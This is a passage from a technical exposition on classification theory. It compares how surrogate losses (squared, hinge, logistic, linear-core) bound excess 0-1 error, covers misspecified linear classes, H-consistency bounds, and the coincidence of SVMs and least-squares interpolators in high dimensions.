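(For other losses one takes H⁻ − H at the same point and then the largest convex function that lies below it.) The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is that for any population and any function f,

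ψ(excess 0-1 risk of f) ≤ excess surrogate risk of f.

The proof has three steps:

1. The classifier loses nothing against the Bayes rule where the two agree, and it loses |2η(x) − 1| where they disagree. Its excess 0-1 risk is the average of these losses over the population.
2. At each input where they disagree, the excess surrogate risk is at least ψ(|2η(x) − 1|), by the definition of ψ.
3. Because ψ is convex, ψ of an average is at most the average of ψ. The left side of the theorem is therefore at most the average in step 2, which is at most the excess surrogate risk.

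If a sequence of functions brings a calibrated surrogate's risk down to its lowest possible value, the functions' 0-1 error goes down to that of the Bayes rule. For any loss that is not calibrated, this fails on some population.

So far, a score of exactly zero has counted as an error whatever the label. For this theorem, it has to count as a prediction of −1, as it does for Bartlett and colleagues. Zero is the best score for squared loss where η = ½, so the earlier convention would give the best function an error of 100% there.

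### The square root for squared loss

For squared loss the theorem also has a direct proof. Averaging the identity for a single input over the population gives

excess squared risk = E(f(x) − (2η(x) − 1))².

Minimising squared loss thus amounts to estimating the function 2η − 1. Where f has the wrong sign, zero lies between f(x) and 2η(x) − 1, so the distance between them is at least |2η(x) − 1|, which is the cost of the wrong prediction. The excess 0-1 risk is therefore at most the average distance, and an average distance is never more than the square root of the average squared distance. Hence

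excess 0-1 risk ≤ √(excess squared risk).

This agrees with the transform ψ(θ) = θ² that *Large margin classifiers*, a shorter account of the same work by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, gives for squared loss. An excess squared risk of 0.01 allows up to 0.1 (10 percentage points) of extra classification error. For hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so an excess risk of 0.01 allows at most 1 percentage point.

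The square-root bound handles noise better than the simple inequality between 0-1 error and squared risk. In the earlier population with η = 0.9 everywhere, the simple inequality could not guarantee an error below 36% even for the best score. That score has zero excess squared risk, so by the square-root bound its error equals that of the Bayes rule, 10%.

When the squared risk itself is small, the simple inequality gives a tighter bound than the square-root inequality. If the e-mail filter had a squared risk of 0.02 on the population, its excess squared risk could be as high as 0.02. The square-root bound would then allow an error up to 14 percentage points above that of the Bayes rule, while the simple inequality would limit the total error to 2%. The firm also could not calculate the square-root bound exactly, because the lowest possible squared risk depends on the unknown η.

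Without further assumptions, the square-root bound is the best possible. Suppose η = 0.55 at every input and the score is just below zero everywhere. The classifier predicts −1 and errs 55% of the time, 10 points more than the Bayes rule. Its excess squared risk is close to (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01, whose square root is 0.1. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, for every loss and each θ, there is a population and a function whose excess 0-1 risk is θ and whose excess surrogate risk is as close to ψ(θ) as one likes. A tighter bound therefore requires a different loss or a restriction on the population.

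### Why flatter losses convert better

The worst case for squared loss has inputs with η close to ½, where the best score is close to zero. What matters there is the shape of the loss around margin 0. If the loss has two derivatives, the conditional risk of a small score s at an input with η slightly above ½ is approximately

φ(0) − |φ′(0)|θs + ½φ″(0)s².

The middle term lowers the risk when the score has the right sign, and the last term raises it for any score away from zero. The best score is |φ′(0)|θ/φ″(0), which lowers the risk by φ′(0)²θ²/(2φ″(0)) compared with a score of zero. For small θ this reduction is ψ(θ). It is proportional to θ², so getting the sign right reduces the surrogate risk very little when the two classes are almost equally likely. The reduction is larger when the curvature φ″(0) is smaller.

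Hinge loss has no curvature between margins −1 and 1. The conditional risk there is 1 − θs, which falls until s = 1, so the gain is θ. The table shows how much extra 0-1 error is possible under each loss when the excess surrogate risk is 0.01.

| Loss | ψ(θ) | Extra error allowed by an excess of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 1 point |
| Squared | θ² | 10 points |
| Squared, but zero for margins above 1 | θ² | 10 points |
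| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 14 points |
| Logistic | about θ²/2 for small θ | 14 points |

Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, extend this contrast from two labels to any task with a finite set of predictions. They show that a convex, piecewise linear surrogate always converts linearly if it is consistent, meaning that reaching the lowest surrogate risk leads to the lowest risk on the task itself. They also show that for smooth surrogates with curvature in every direction, no conversion can be better than a square root. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, sharpen the second result for two labels. They show that if a convex loss has two continuous derivatives, a negative slope at 0 and positive curvature at 0, then its ψ lies between two constant multiples of θ² for small θ.

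Smoothing the hinge loss changes how much extra classification error a given excess risk allows. Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, study the loss (1/k) ln(1 + e^(k(1 − m))), which approaches the hinge loss as k grows. For this loss, an excess risk of 0.01 allows about 8.6 percentage points of extra error at k = 1 and about 3.4 at k = 5, compared with 1 for the hinge loss.

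Mahdavi and colleagues also state an explicit bound in which the conversion is nearly linear for every k, but that bound is wrong. At k = 1, if η = 0.505 everywhere and the score is just below zero, the excess surrogate risk is about 0.00014. Their formula then limits the excess 0-1 risk to at most about 0.0014, but it is actually 0.01. The proof shows that a certain inequality implies an earlier one, but the bound needs the converse.

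A loss can be convex and smooth and still have a linear conversion, which researchers for some time believed was impossible. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) constructs such losses for every task with finitely many possible predictions, though the method also needs a specially designed rule for turning scores into predictions. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) gives a simpler construction that works with the ordinary sign rule. The loss is a straight line with slope −1 between margins −1 and 1, with a smooth curve attached at each end. One version equals 2 − m for margins m between −1 and 1, e^(1 − m) above 1, and 2 + e^(−1 − m) below −1. On the straight part the conditional risk at score s is 2 − θs, so a score of 1 lowers the risk by θ compared with a score of 0, just as with the hinge loss.

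The square root therefore comes from curvature at margin 0, not from smoothness alone. Mohri and Zhong confirm this on a single biased coin, with η between 0.5001 and 0.6. When they plot the excess 0-1 risk against the excess surrogate risk on logarithmic scales, the slope is about 1 for their loss and about ½ for logistic loss. If the straight part of their loss runs only from −τ to τ, the excess 0-1 risk can be up to 1/τ times the excess surrogate risk. At τ = 0.00001, the curve for their loss coincides with the one for logistic loss.

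### When few inputs are close calls

The square root is only attained when the classifier makes its wrong predictions at inputs with η near ½. If such inputs are rare, the bound improves. Bartlett and colleagues use a condition from Mammen and Tsybakov to make this precise. A population has noise exponent α, a number from 0 to 1, if there is a constant c such that for every classifier

P(the classifier disagrees with the Bayes rule) ≤ c (excess 0-1 risk)^α.

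With α = 0 and c = 1, this holds for every population. With α = 1, it requires |2η − 1| to be at least 1/c everywhere, so each disagreement adds at least a fixed amount to the classification error. Values in between limit how much probability lies near η = ½. If the probability that η is within ε of ½, but not equal to ½, is at most a constant times ε^β, then α = β/(1 + β).

The improved bound for squared loss has a short proof. In it, δ is the excess 0-1 risk, Δ is the excess squared risk, and q is the probability that the classifier disagrees with the Bayes rule.

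1. As before, δ is at most the average of |f − (2η − 1)| over the population, counting only the inputs where the two disagree.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most √(qΔ). The earlier argument used only q ≤ 1.
3. The noise condition gives q ≤ cδ^α, so δ² ≤ cδ^α Δ. Dividing by δ^α and taking a root gives δ ≤ (cΔ)^(1/(2 − α)).

The exponent rises from ½ at α = 0 to 1 at α = 1, where squared loss converts linearly, as hinge loss always does. Three populations show the size of the improvement:

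| α | Population | c | Extra error at Δ = 0.01 | Extra error at Δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 10 points | 1 point |
| ½ | 2η − 1 spread evenly between −1 and 1 | √2 | 5.8 points | 0.27 points |
| 1 | each label wrong at most 10% of the time | 1.25 | 1.25 points | 0.0125 points |

The algorithm can benefit from the condition without being given α, because the condition is used only in the analysis. Bartlett and colleagues prove a version for every calibrated loss by treating the noisy and less noisy inputs separately, and show that it never gives a slower rate than the original theorem. The condition is hard to check in practice because it concerns how η behaves near ½, where labels carry the least information.

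### What the conversion does to learning rates

So far we have treated the excess surrogate risk as a fixed number. In practice it depends on the sample size n, and converting it to a bound on the 0-1 error changes how fast the bound falls as n grows.

Getting close to the lowest squared risk in a class takes relatively few training points. With n points and a bounded linear class with p parameters, the squared risk of the least-squares fit exceeds the lowest in the class by order p/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Comparing training and population risk for all functions in the class at once gives a bound of only order 1/√n. The faster rate relies on the strict convexity of squared loss. When a function is close to the best one in the class, the two have nearly the same loss on each point, so the difference between their average losses varies little from sample to sample, and fewer points are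 enough to tell which is better.

If the class contains 2η − 1, the square root turns p/n into √(p/n). With the 11 parameters and 100,000 messages of the running example, p/n is 0.00011 and its square root is 0.0105, or about 1 percentage point, ignoring constants. Halving this figure takes four times as many messages.

If the estimate converges more slowly, with excess squared risk of order 1/√n, the excess 0-1 risk is of order n^(−1/4), which is 5.6 percentage points at n = 100,000, and halving it takes sixteen times as many messages. *Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi, 2018) reports this rate for kernel ridge regression, which fits a function from a very rich class by least squares with a penalty on its norm. The paper also gives faster rates under a condition that generalises the noise exponent to more than two labels.

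Hinge loss typically has an estimation rate of 1/√n, and its linear conversion to classification error leaves that rate unchanged. Frongillo and Waggoner point out that squared loss often gives the same final rate, because its conversion takes a square root, which turns its faster estimation rate of 1/n into 1/√n.

Bartlett and colleagues study this trade-off by varying the curvature of the loss. For margins m between −1 and 1, their losses have the form |m|^r − 2m plus a constant. Setting r = 2 gives squared loss, and a larger r makes the loss less curved around 0. The last column of the table combines their estimation rates with their conversion exponents. It ignores constants and logarithms and does not assume a noise condition.

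| r | Excess surrogate risk | Conversion exponent | Excess 0-1 risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | n^(−1) | 1/3 | n^(−1/3) |
| 2 | n^(−1) | 1/2 | n^(−1/2) |
| 3.5 | n^(−0.7) | 5/7 | n^(−1/2) |

When r is at least 2, the gain in conversion exactly cancels the loss in estimation. When r is below 2, extra curvature makes the conversion worse without speeding up the estimation. When the noise exponent is 1, conversion is linear for every calibrated loss, so the estimation rate determines the overall rate, which is n^(−1) for r = 2 but only n^(−0.7) for r = 3.5.

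They also ran simulations with ten features and between 10 and 10,000 training points, with 25 data sets per setting. With enough points, the excess surrogate risk fell at almost exactly the predicted rate for r = 1.5 and r = 2, and at roughly the predicted rate for r = 3.5. Every classifier's excess 0-1 risk was below the bound from the ψ-transform.

### The part that more data cannot remove

These rates assume that the class contains the ideal function, 2η − 1. If it does not, the excess squared risk has two parts. The estimation error is the gap between the fitted function and the best function in the class, and it shrinks as n grows. The approximation error is the gap between the best function in the class and 2η − 1, and it does not depend on n. Zhang puts both under the same root:

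excess 0-1 risk ≤ √(approximation error + estimation error).

Suppose the approximation error is 0.04 and the estimation error is 11/n. The bound is 22.4 points at n = 1,100, 20.2 points at n = 11,000 and 20.03 points at n = 100,000. It never falls below √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 points, however large the sample. For hinge loss, an approximation error of 0.04 would keep the bound from falling below 4 points. But approximation error measures something different under each loss, and a model class may have a small error under one and a large error under the other.

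The classification error can reach its minimum even when the approximation error keeps the bound above that minimum. If there is no label noise and the class consists of all functions with scores between −0.8 and 0.8, the best scores are 0.8 and −0.8. Each misses its ideal value by 0.2, so the approximation error is 0.04, but the classifier makes no mistakes. If instead η = 0.6 everywhere and the class consists of all functions with scores below zero, the approximation error is also (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04, but every classifier in the class errs 60% of the time, 20 percentage points more than the best possible classifier.

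The approximation error depends on the loss as well as on the class. Zhang recommends a version of squared loss that is zero for margins above 1. It has the same ψ as squared loss, and its approximation error is never larger. If the four points of the earlier example are equally likely, the best line under ordinary squared loss has an approximation error of 0.53. The square-root bound then allows up to 73 percentage points of extra classification error, while the actual figure is 25. Under the modified loss, the line 2x − 1 has zero loss at all four points, so the approximation error is zero and the best line makes no mistakes. The modified loss does not fix failures like the one in the Ben-David construction, where the linear class still has a large approximation error.

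The other remedy is to use a larger class. Zhang calls a class universal for a loss if its approximation error is zero for every function η, and shows that some kernel methods use such classes. A universal class is too large to fit directly to a finite sample, so the algorithm limits the complexity of the function and relaxes the limit as n grows. If the limit is relaxed slowly enough, both errors go to zero and the classifier's error approaches that of the Bayes rule.

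How fast the bound falls depends on how quickly the approximation error falls as the class grows. If p parameters left an approximation error of 1/p, for example, the sum 1/p + p/n would be smallest at p = √n. With 100,000 messages, that means about 316 parameters, an excess squared risk of about 0.0063 and a bound of 8 points. The bound would fall in proportion to n^(−1/4).

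## Where the two views part: when the best rule is not in the class

The guarantee of Bartlett and colleagues compares a classifier with every possible function, while the counterexamples of Ben-David and colleagues fix a linear class in advance. Both are correct, and which one applies depends on whether the class contains the function that minimises the expected loss over all functions. For squared loss that function is 2η(x) − 1, whose sign is the Bayes rule. If it is linear, least squares finds it given enough data. If it is not, the linear class is misspecified, and calibration alone gives no guarantee for the least-squares fit.

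The class is usually misspecified. For example, 2η − 1 stays between −1 and 1, but a non-constant linear function does not when the inputs are unbounded. A classifier only needs the right sign, however, and a linear fit can have the right sign everywhere even if its values are wrong.

### Two Gaussian classes with the same covariance

Suppose the inputs with label +1 follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₊, and those with label −1 a Gaussian with mean μ₋. Both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Let p be the share of +1 labels, δ = μ₊ − μ₋ the difference of the means, and x₀ the midpoint between them. Dividing the two densities gives

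ln(η/(1 − η)) = a·(x − x₀) + ln(p/(1 − p)), with a = Σ⁻¹δ.

The Bayes boundary is therefore flat, and a gives its direction. The function 2η − 1 is an S-shaped curve along that direction, so the linear class is misspecified for squared loss. Least squares finds the direction anyway:

1. The least-squares weights w, leaving out the constant, solve Cov(x) w = Cov(x, y).
2. Here Cov(x, y) = 2p(1 − p)δ. The covariance of all inputs together is Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ, where the second term comes from the distance between the means.
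3. Rearranging gives Σw = p(1 − p)(2 − δ·w)δ, so w is a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ = a. Solving for the multiple gives 2p(1 − p)/(1 + p(1 − p)D²), where D² = δ·Σ⁻¹δ. This is positive.

If the classes are balanced, the labels average 0 and the inputs average x₀. The least-squares fit passes through these averages, so its score is zero at x₀, which is also the Bayes boundary. For example, with one feature, class means of 1 and −1, and variance 1 within each class, least squares gives f(x) = x/2, while 2η − 1 is tanh(x). The excess squared risk is about 0.05, so the square-root bound allows up to 22 percentage points of extra classification error, although the actual extra error is zero.

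With unbalanced classes, least squares still finds the right direction but sets the wrong threshold. The Bayes boundary is where a·(x − x₀) = −ln(p/(1 − p)), and the least-squares boundary is where a·(x − x₀) = −(2p − 1)/(2p(1 − p)). At p = 0.9 the right-hand sides are −2.2 and −4.4. In the one-feature example, this puts the boundaries at −1.10 and −2.22, with errors of 7.0% for the Bayes rule and 8.9% for least squares. Always predicting +1 would err 10% of the time, so using the feature could cut the error by 3.0 percentage points, but least squares cuts it by only 1.1. The threshold can be corrected by keeping the least-squares direction, sorting the training points by score, and choosing the threshold with the fewest mistakes, which takes little computation.

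### Labels that depend on a single projection

A second favourable case drops the two clusters. Let x be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and let η(x) = g(t), where t = u·x is a single weighted sum of the features and g is increasing. The part of x that is uncorrelated with t is also independent of t, because x is Gaussian. It therefore tells us nothing about the label and drops out of the average of xy. What remains is

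E(xy) = κΣu, with κ = E(t(2g(t) − 1))/(u·Σu).

The least-squares weights are Σ⁻¹E(xy) = κu, and κ is positive because g is increasing. So least squares finds the direction u even when g is unknown.

The threshold is right if g is symmetric, meaning g(−t) = 1 − g(t), but can be wrong otherwise. Suppose t has variance 1 and the label is +1 exactly when t > 1. There is no noise, and the linear rule with its boundary at t = 1 makes no mistakes. Least squares puts the boundary at t = 1.41 and misclassifies the 8% of points between 1 and 1.41.

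Vijaykumar and Lazar Reich (2022), in *Classification as Direction Recovery*, prove a version for every convex loss. They assume that the distribution of x looks the same after any rotation, as a Gaussian with independent features of equal variance does, and they use no constant term. Their argument is one of symmetry. Rotating the inputs about the axis u changes neither their distribution nor η, so rotating a minimiser about u gives another minimiser. If the minimiser is unique, it must lie on the axis. (Convexity alone doesn't make it unique, but the average of all the rotated copies is also a minimiser, and that average lies on the axis.)

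Independent features are not enough without the rotational symmetry. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, with label +1 when x₁ > 3x₂. The least-squares score is (3x₁ − 13x₂)/9. Its boundary is too flat and misclassifies 1 point in 39, or 2.6%. Vijaykumar and Lazar Reich found the same kind of failure in simulations that used this direction but had noisy labels, with η a logistic function of the projection. The excess 0-1 error went to zero under both squared and logistic loss when the features were Gaussian, but under neither loss when they were uniform.

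### Measuring the angle instead of the distance

Multiplying a score by a positive number changes its squared loss but none of its predictions. Vijaykumar and Lazar Reich use this to tighten the square-root bound. Write f* for 2η − 1 and ‖f‖ for √E(f²), and define the angle θ between f and f* by cos θ = E(f f*)/(‖f‖ ‖f*‖). For angles below 90° they prove

excess 0-1 risk ≤ ‖f*‖ sin θ.

To prove this, we apply the square-root bound to tf instead of f, for any t > 0. The left side stays the same, and the right side becomes the distance from tf to f*. The shortest such distance is ‖f*‖ sin θ, by the geometry of a right-angled triangle.

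The new bound is never weaker than the old one. For an unrestricted least-squares fit the two are equal, because minimising squared loss already gives the best multiple. In the four-point example, the angle is 47° and the bound is still 73 points. The new bound is stronger when something else, such as a limit on the norm of the weights, has shrunk the scores.

Limiting the norm of the weights can also change their direction. If w is the unrestricted least-squares solution for features with mean zero and covariance Σ, the solution under a binding limit is (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σw, where λ grows as the limit tightens. When the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the limit only shortens w. Otherwise, it shrinks w more in some directions than in others. A general bound from Vijaykumar and Lazar Reich implies that the sine of the angle between w and the restricted solution is at most (σ₁ −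 σ₂)/(σ₁ + σ₂), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ. For two features with equal variances and correlation 0.5, the sine is at most 0.5, so the angle is at most 30°.

Their simulations show this effect. They drew two features uniformly between −1/8 and 1/8 and set η(x) = ½ + x₁ − 3x₂, so that 2η − 1 was linear. Then they fitted least squares with norm limits too small to allow the true weights. With uncorrelated features, the excess 0-1 error went to zero as the sample grew, but the excess squared risk did not. With correlated features, neither went to zero. Minimising logistic loss on the uncorrelated data also gave an optimal classifier, a case their theory does not cover.

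The paper calls these fits misspecified, but they are misspecified only because of the norm limit. Uncorrelated features don't help when the misspecification comes from the shape of 2η − 1. A linear change of coordinates can make any features uncorrelated, but it doesn't change the unrestricted least-squares predictions, so it can't correct any that were wrong.

When the inputs have rotational symmetry and 2η − 1 is linear, the excess error at angle θ is exactly ½(1 − cos θ) E|f*|. (The paper has 1/π instead of ½, which cannot be right, because at 180° every prediction is reversed and the excess must equal E|f*|.) At 10° the excess is 0.8% of E|f*|, while the general bound is 17% of ‖f*‖. The excess is small because the wrong predictions all lie near the boundary, where the two labels are almost equally likely and each mistake adds little. For small angles the excess grows as θ², so it falls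 as 1/n rather than 1/√n as the sample size n increases.

### Bounds for a restricted class

The results so far assume something about the inputs. Another line of work tries to make the comparison itself fit the class. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a doctoral thesis, develops H-consistency bounds, where H is the class of functions from which the algorithm chooses. Let R(h) be the 0-1 risk of a function h in H and S(h) its surrogate risk, and let R* and S* be the lowest values of each within H. One would like a bound of the form

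R(h) − R* ≤ Γ(S(h) − S*),

where Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. It would mean that the surrogate's best linear function is also the best linear classifier. The four-point example rules this out for squared loss, since the least-squares line has S(h) − S* = 0 but R(h) − R* = 0.25.

Zhong therefore adds a term for each loss, the minimisability gap. For the surrogate it is

M_S = S* − E(lowest conditional risk that any member of H reaches at x).

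The first term requires one function to serve all inputs. The second lets the class use a different member at each input, so it is never larger. With M_R defined in the same way for the 0-1 loss, an H-consistency bound is

R(h) − R* + M_R ≤ Γ(S(h) − S* + M_S).

The function Γ is the inverse of a transform like the ψ-transform, except that the scores must come from H. For linear functions, Zhong limits the norm of the weights and, separately, the size of the constant term, which we take to be at most K. K matters because at x = 0 the score is just the constant term. If K is below θ = |2η − 1|, no function in H attains the best squared-loss score at that input, and the best available score has size K. Getting the sign right then lowers the conditional risk by θ² − (θ − K)² = 2Kθ − K² instead of θ². The table gives the transforms for three losses, with squared loss set to zero for margins above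 1, as in the thesis.

| Loss | Transform | At θ = 0.8, K = 0.5 | At θ = 0.8, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | min(K, 1)θ | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Squared, zero above margin 1 | θ² up to θ = K, then 2Kθ − K² | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) up to θ = tanh K, then a straight line | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The limit has no effect on the e-mail filter. Its weights can have norm up to 5 and its constant feature is 0.5, so every message can receive any score between −2.5 and 2.5. That range includes every possible value of 2η − 1, so the transform is θ² and Γ is the square root.

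Smooth losses with curvature at margin 0 also have a square-root rate here, as long as the class can produce small positive and negative scores at every input. Zhong proves the same rate for the usual smooth losses with more than two labels, where the constant can also depend on the number of labels. With 100 labels, the bound for one member of a family that includes cross-entropy (logistic loss for several labels) is about 3.2 times the bound for cross-entropy.

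### What the gap term contains

In an H-consistency bound, S* cancels because it appears once with a minus sign and once, inside M_S, with a plus sign. The right side is therefore the surrogate risk of h minus the average of the lowest conditional risks within the class. If the class can give any score at any single input, as unrestricted linear functions with a constant can, those are also the lowest conditional risks over all functions. M_S is then the amount by which the best surrogate risk in the class exceeds the best over all functions. The right side becomes the ordinary excess surrogate risk, the left side becomes the ordinary excess 0-1 risk, and the bound is the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues applied to linear functions.

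In the four-point example, a line can match any one label exactly, so the average of the lowest conditional risks is 0 and M_S equals the squared risk of the best line, 0.53. The table gives the resulting bound for the surrogate's minimiser. It also covers the Ben-David construction with 10% of the points far out and the rest at distance 0.1, where M_R is 0.1.

| Population | Loss | Surrogate gap | Extra error allowed over the best linear rule | Actual extra error |
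|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four points | Squared | 0.53 | 73 points | 25 points |
| Four points | Hinge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben-David construction | Squared | 0.999 | 90 points | 80 points |
| Ben-David construction | Hinge | 0.99 | 89 points | 80 points |

For squared loss on the four points, the bound is even weaker than the 53% given by the simple inequality between 0-1 error and squared risk.

Zhong states that driving S(h) − S* to zero does not in general drive R(h) − R* to zero, citing the work of Ben-David and colleagues on linear models. Zhong also shows that the gap vanishes exactly when one function in H reaches the lowest conditional risk at almost every input. With noise-free labels and squared loss, that function must equal +1 on all positive inputs and −1 on all negative ones. A line can do this only if the inputs take just two values.

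Whether a class is misspecified therefore depends on the loss. For two Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the ideal score for logistic loss is ln(η/(1 − η)), which is linear, so the gap is zero and minimising logistic loss gives the right threshold even when the classes are unbalanced. When η itself is linear, as in the simulations with norm limits, squared loss has no gap but logistic loss does.

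H-consistency bounds improve on the older theorem when the class limits the size of the scores but not their shape. In the earlier example, where labels are noise-free and the class contains all functions with scores between −0.8 and 0.8, the square-root bound allows 20 points of extra error for a best function that makes no mistakes. The gap is zero because that function is the best available at every input, so the H-consistency bound correctly gives an extra error of zero. Norm limits on linear functions are different because they can change the direction of the weights as well as shrink the scores.

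### Linear-core surrogates

The square root enlarges whatever is left in the gap, which a loss with a one-for-one conversion would at least avoid. Hinge loss has such a conversion but is not smooth. The linear-core losses of Mohri and Zhong are smooth everywhere and also have a one-for-one conversion, because they are linear around margin 0. Besides the exponential version described earlier, they include a one-sided version that equals 2 − m for every margin m up to 1 and e^(1 − m) above that.

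The benefit of smoothness is faster optimisation. For smooth convex losses, the excess training loss after T steps of gradient descent is of order 1/T, while for losses with kinks the standard guarantee is 1/√T. Ignoring constants, getting within 0.001 of the minimum takes about a thousand steps in the first case and a million in the second.

For two labels, Mohri and Zhong prove an H-consistency bound with Γ(t) = t for every class that can give any score at any single input. As they say, the guarantee "remains valid even for misspecified models", but it contains the same gap. Linear-core losses are convex with negative slope at 0, so they fail on the Ben-David construction like every other such loss. For the version in the table above, the gap is 1.99 and the bound is 189 percentage points, which is too large to rule out any error rate.

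A margin gives a more useful guarantee for linear rules. Suppose some linear rule with norm at most B has margin at least 1 on all but a fraction ν of the points, and multiply its weights by k ≥ 1. The one-sided loss is then at most e^(1 − k) on the good points and at most 2 + kB on the rest. Since the loss is at least 2 wherever a prediction is wrong, the minimiser's 0-1 error is at most

½(e^(1 − k) + ν(2 + kB)).

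For ν = 0.00001 and B = 1000, the linear-core loss with k = 5.6 guarantees an error of at most 3.3%. Under the same conditions, hinge loss guarantees at most 1.0%, while the error with squared loss can be 7.8% or more. The linear-core loss is smooth, but its bound here is about three times that of hinge loss because its tail never quite reaches zero.

Mohri and Zhong's theorem extending the one-for-one bound to more than two labels, with a loss that adds up the linear-core loss over all the wrong labels, is false. A counterexample has one input whose three labels have probabilities 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20, and scores that put the second label barely ahead of the first. The excess 0-1 risk is 0.02, but with the two-sided exponential version of the loss and the best such scores, the excess surrogate risk is only about 0.0013. The proof assumes that one set of scores can be optimal for every pair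 of labels at once. The optimal scores for each pair give a consistent ordering of the labels, but the gaps between those scores are not consistent across pairs. The paper's theorem for structured outputs, such as sequences of tags, relies on the same step and includes this case. The two-label theorem does not need the assumption and still holds.

The experiments mostly test other properties of the loss. Mohri and Zhong trained ResNet-18, a neural network that classifies images, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They corrupted between 20% and 60% of the training labels, choosing ambiguous images more often. With 30% corrupted, test accuracy was 80.5% for the linear-core loss and 77.8% for cross-entropy. With 60% corrupted, the accuracies were 39.9% and 37.5%, respectively. A variant of cross-entropy designed for noisy labels did no better than cross-entropy.

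They attribute the advantage to the constant slope, which gives every point with margin below 1 equal influence on the model, however wrong its label looks. The comparison omits hinge loss, which has the same constant slope, so the results don't show whether smoothness contributed. The network is also far more flexible than a linear rule, so the experiment provides little evidence about misspecification.

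The largest gains were in speed. On a task of tagging words in sentences, with the number of possible tags artificially raised to 4,000, a model trained with the linear-core loss reached 83% accuracy in 4.5 seconds. A standard method that sums over all pairs of neighbouring tags took 78.4 seconds. The linear-core method estimates its gradient from a few randomly sampled outputs, so the computation per step hardly depends on the number of tags.

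## The view that with more parameters than data the training loss matters little

The earlier failures of squared loss arose because no linear function could give every point its ideal score. With enough features, a linear function can do this on the training set. If the n input vectors are linearly independent, which requires d ≥ n features, some weight vector gives every training point a score equal to its label, whatever the labels are. Its squared loss and 0-1 error on the training set are both zero. When d > n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels exactly, and their predictions on new points can differ greatly. The training loss then matters only because it affects which of these vectors training selects.

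Muthukumar and colleagues study this selection in a linear model with Gaussian features. Each input has d features with mean zero and possibly different variances, and no constant feature. The label is the sign of a linear function of the features, flipped with probability ν below ½.

### What each loss selects

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Where it ends up depends on the loss:

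- With squared loss and zero starting weights, it converges to the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector whose margin is exactly 1 on every training point.
- With logistic loss, the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), the shortest weight vector whose margin is at least 1 on every training point.

Hinge loss is zero for every weight vector with a margin of at least 1 on every training example, so minimising it gives the same SVM if the algorithm picks the shortest such vector.

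A support vector is a training point whose margin under the SVM is exactly 1. If every training point is a support vector, the SVM and the interpolator are the same. If the only training points are (1, 0) and (2, 1), both labelled +1, the SVM has weights (1, 0) and margins 1 and 2. The interpolator must make both margins 1, which requires the longer weight vector (1, −1). If the second point is at (0.5, 1) instead, the weights (1, 0) give it a margin of 0.5, which is too small for the SVM. Both methods then have weights (1, 0.5), which make both margins 1.

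Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, prove the general rule that every training point is a support vector exactly when, for each point, the interpolator trained on all the other points gives it a margin below 1. Under this condition, no point has a margin above 1, which squared loss would penalise.

### Why many features make every point a support vector

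The proof by Muthukumar and colleagues uses the fact that random vectors in high dimensions are almost orthogonal:

1. The interpolator is a weighted sum of the training inputs, w = Σ βᵢxᵢ. Its coefficients solve Kβ = y, where K is the matrix of inner products xᵢ·xⱼ.
2. If yᵢβᵢ is positive for every i, the interpolator is also the SVM. To see this, take any v whose margins are all at least 1. Then w·v = Σ (yᵢβᵢ)(yᵢ v·xᵢ) ≥ Σ yᵢβᵢ = w·w, so v cannot be shorter than w.
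3. If the d features are independent with variance 1, each xᵢ·xᵢ is close to d, while xᵢ·xⱼ is typically of size √d. When d is much larger than n, K is therefore close to d times the identity matrix. Each βᵢ is then close to yᵢ/d, and yᵢβᵢ is close to 1/d, which is positive.

If the labels do not depend on the features, their theorem guarantees that all n points are support vectors with probability at least 1 − 2/n when the number of features d exceeds 10n ln n + n − 1. For 32 points, 1,141 features are enough, and the probability is at least 93.75%.

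The exact threshold is lower. For independent Gaussian features of equal variance, it is d = 2n ln n when n is large, as Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) prove in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*. The leave-one-out rule explains this number. The interpolator trained on the other points is roughly (1/d)Σ yⱼxⱼ. Its score at the omitted point is a sum of about n terms of size 1/√d with random signs, so its standard deviation is about √(n/d). The largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, or √(2n ln n/d), which is below 1 if d > 2n ln n.

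The threshold is about 222 features for 32 points and about 2.3 million for the 100,000 messages of the running example. The e-mail filter, with 11 parameters, is far below it. Ardeshir and colleagues also simulated six feature distributions, with 400 data sets for each combination of n and d, and found the same cutoff in all six.

If d grows only in proportion to n, the two solutions almost never coincide exactly. They can still be close, since a formula that Hsu and colleagues quote from Buhot and Gordon implies that about 99.8% of the points are support vectors when d = 10n.

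The number of features can be misleading when their variances differ, because a few features with large variances may dominate. Hsu and colleagues use two effective dimensions instead. The sum of the variances divided by the largest variance must be well above n ln n, and the square of that sum divided by the sum of the squared variances must be well above n. The original theorem used the larger thresholds n^(3/2) ln n and n² ln n, respectively.

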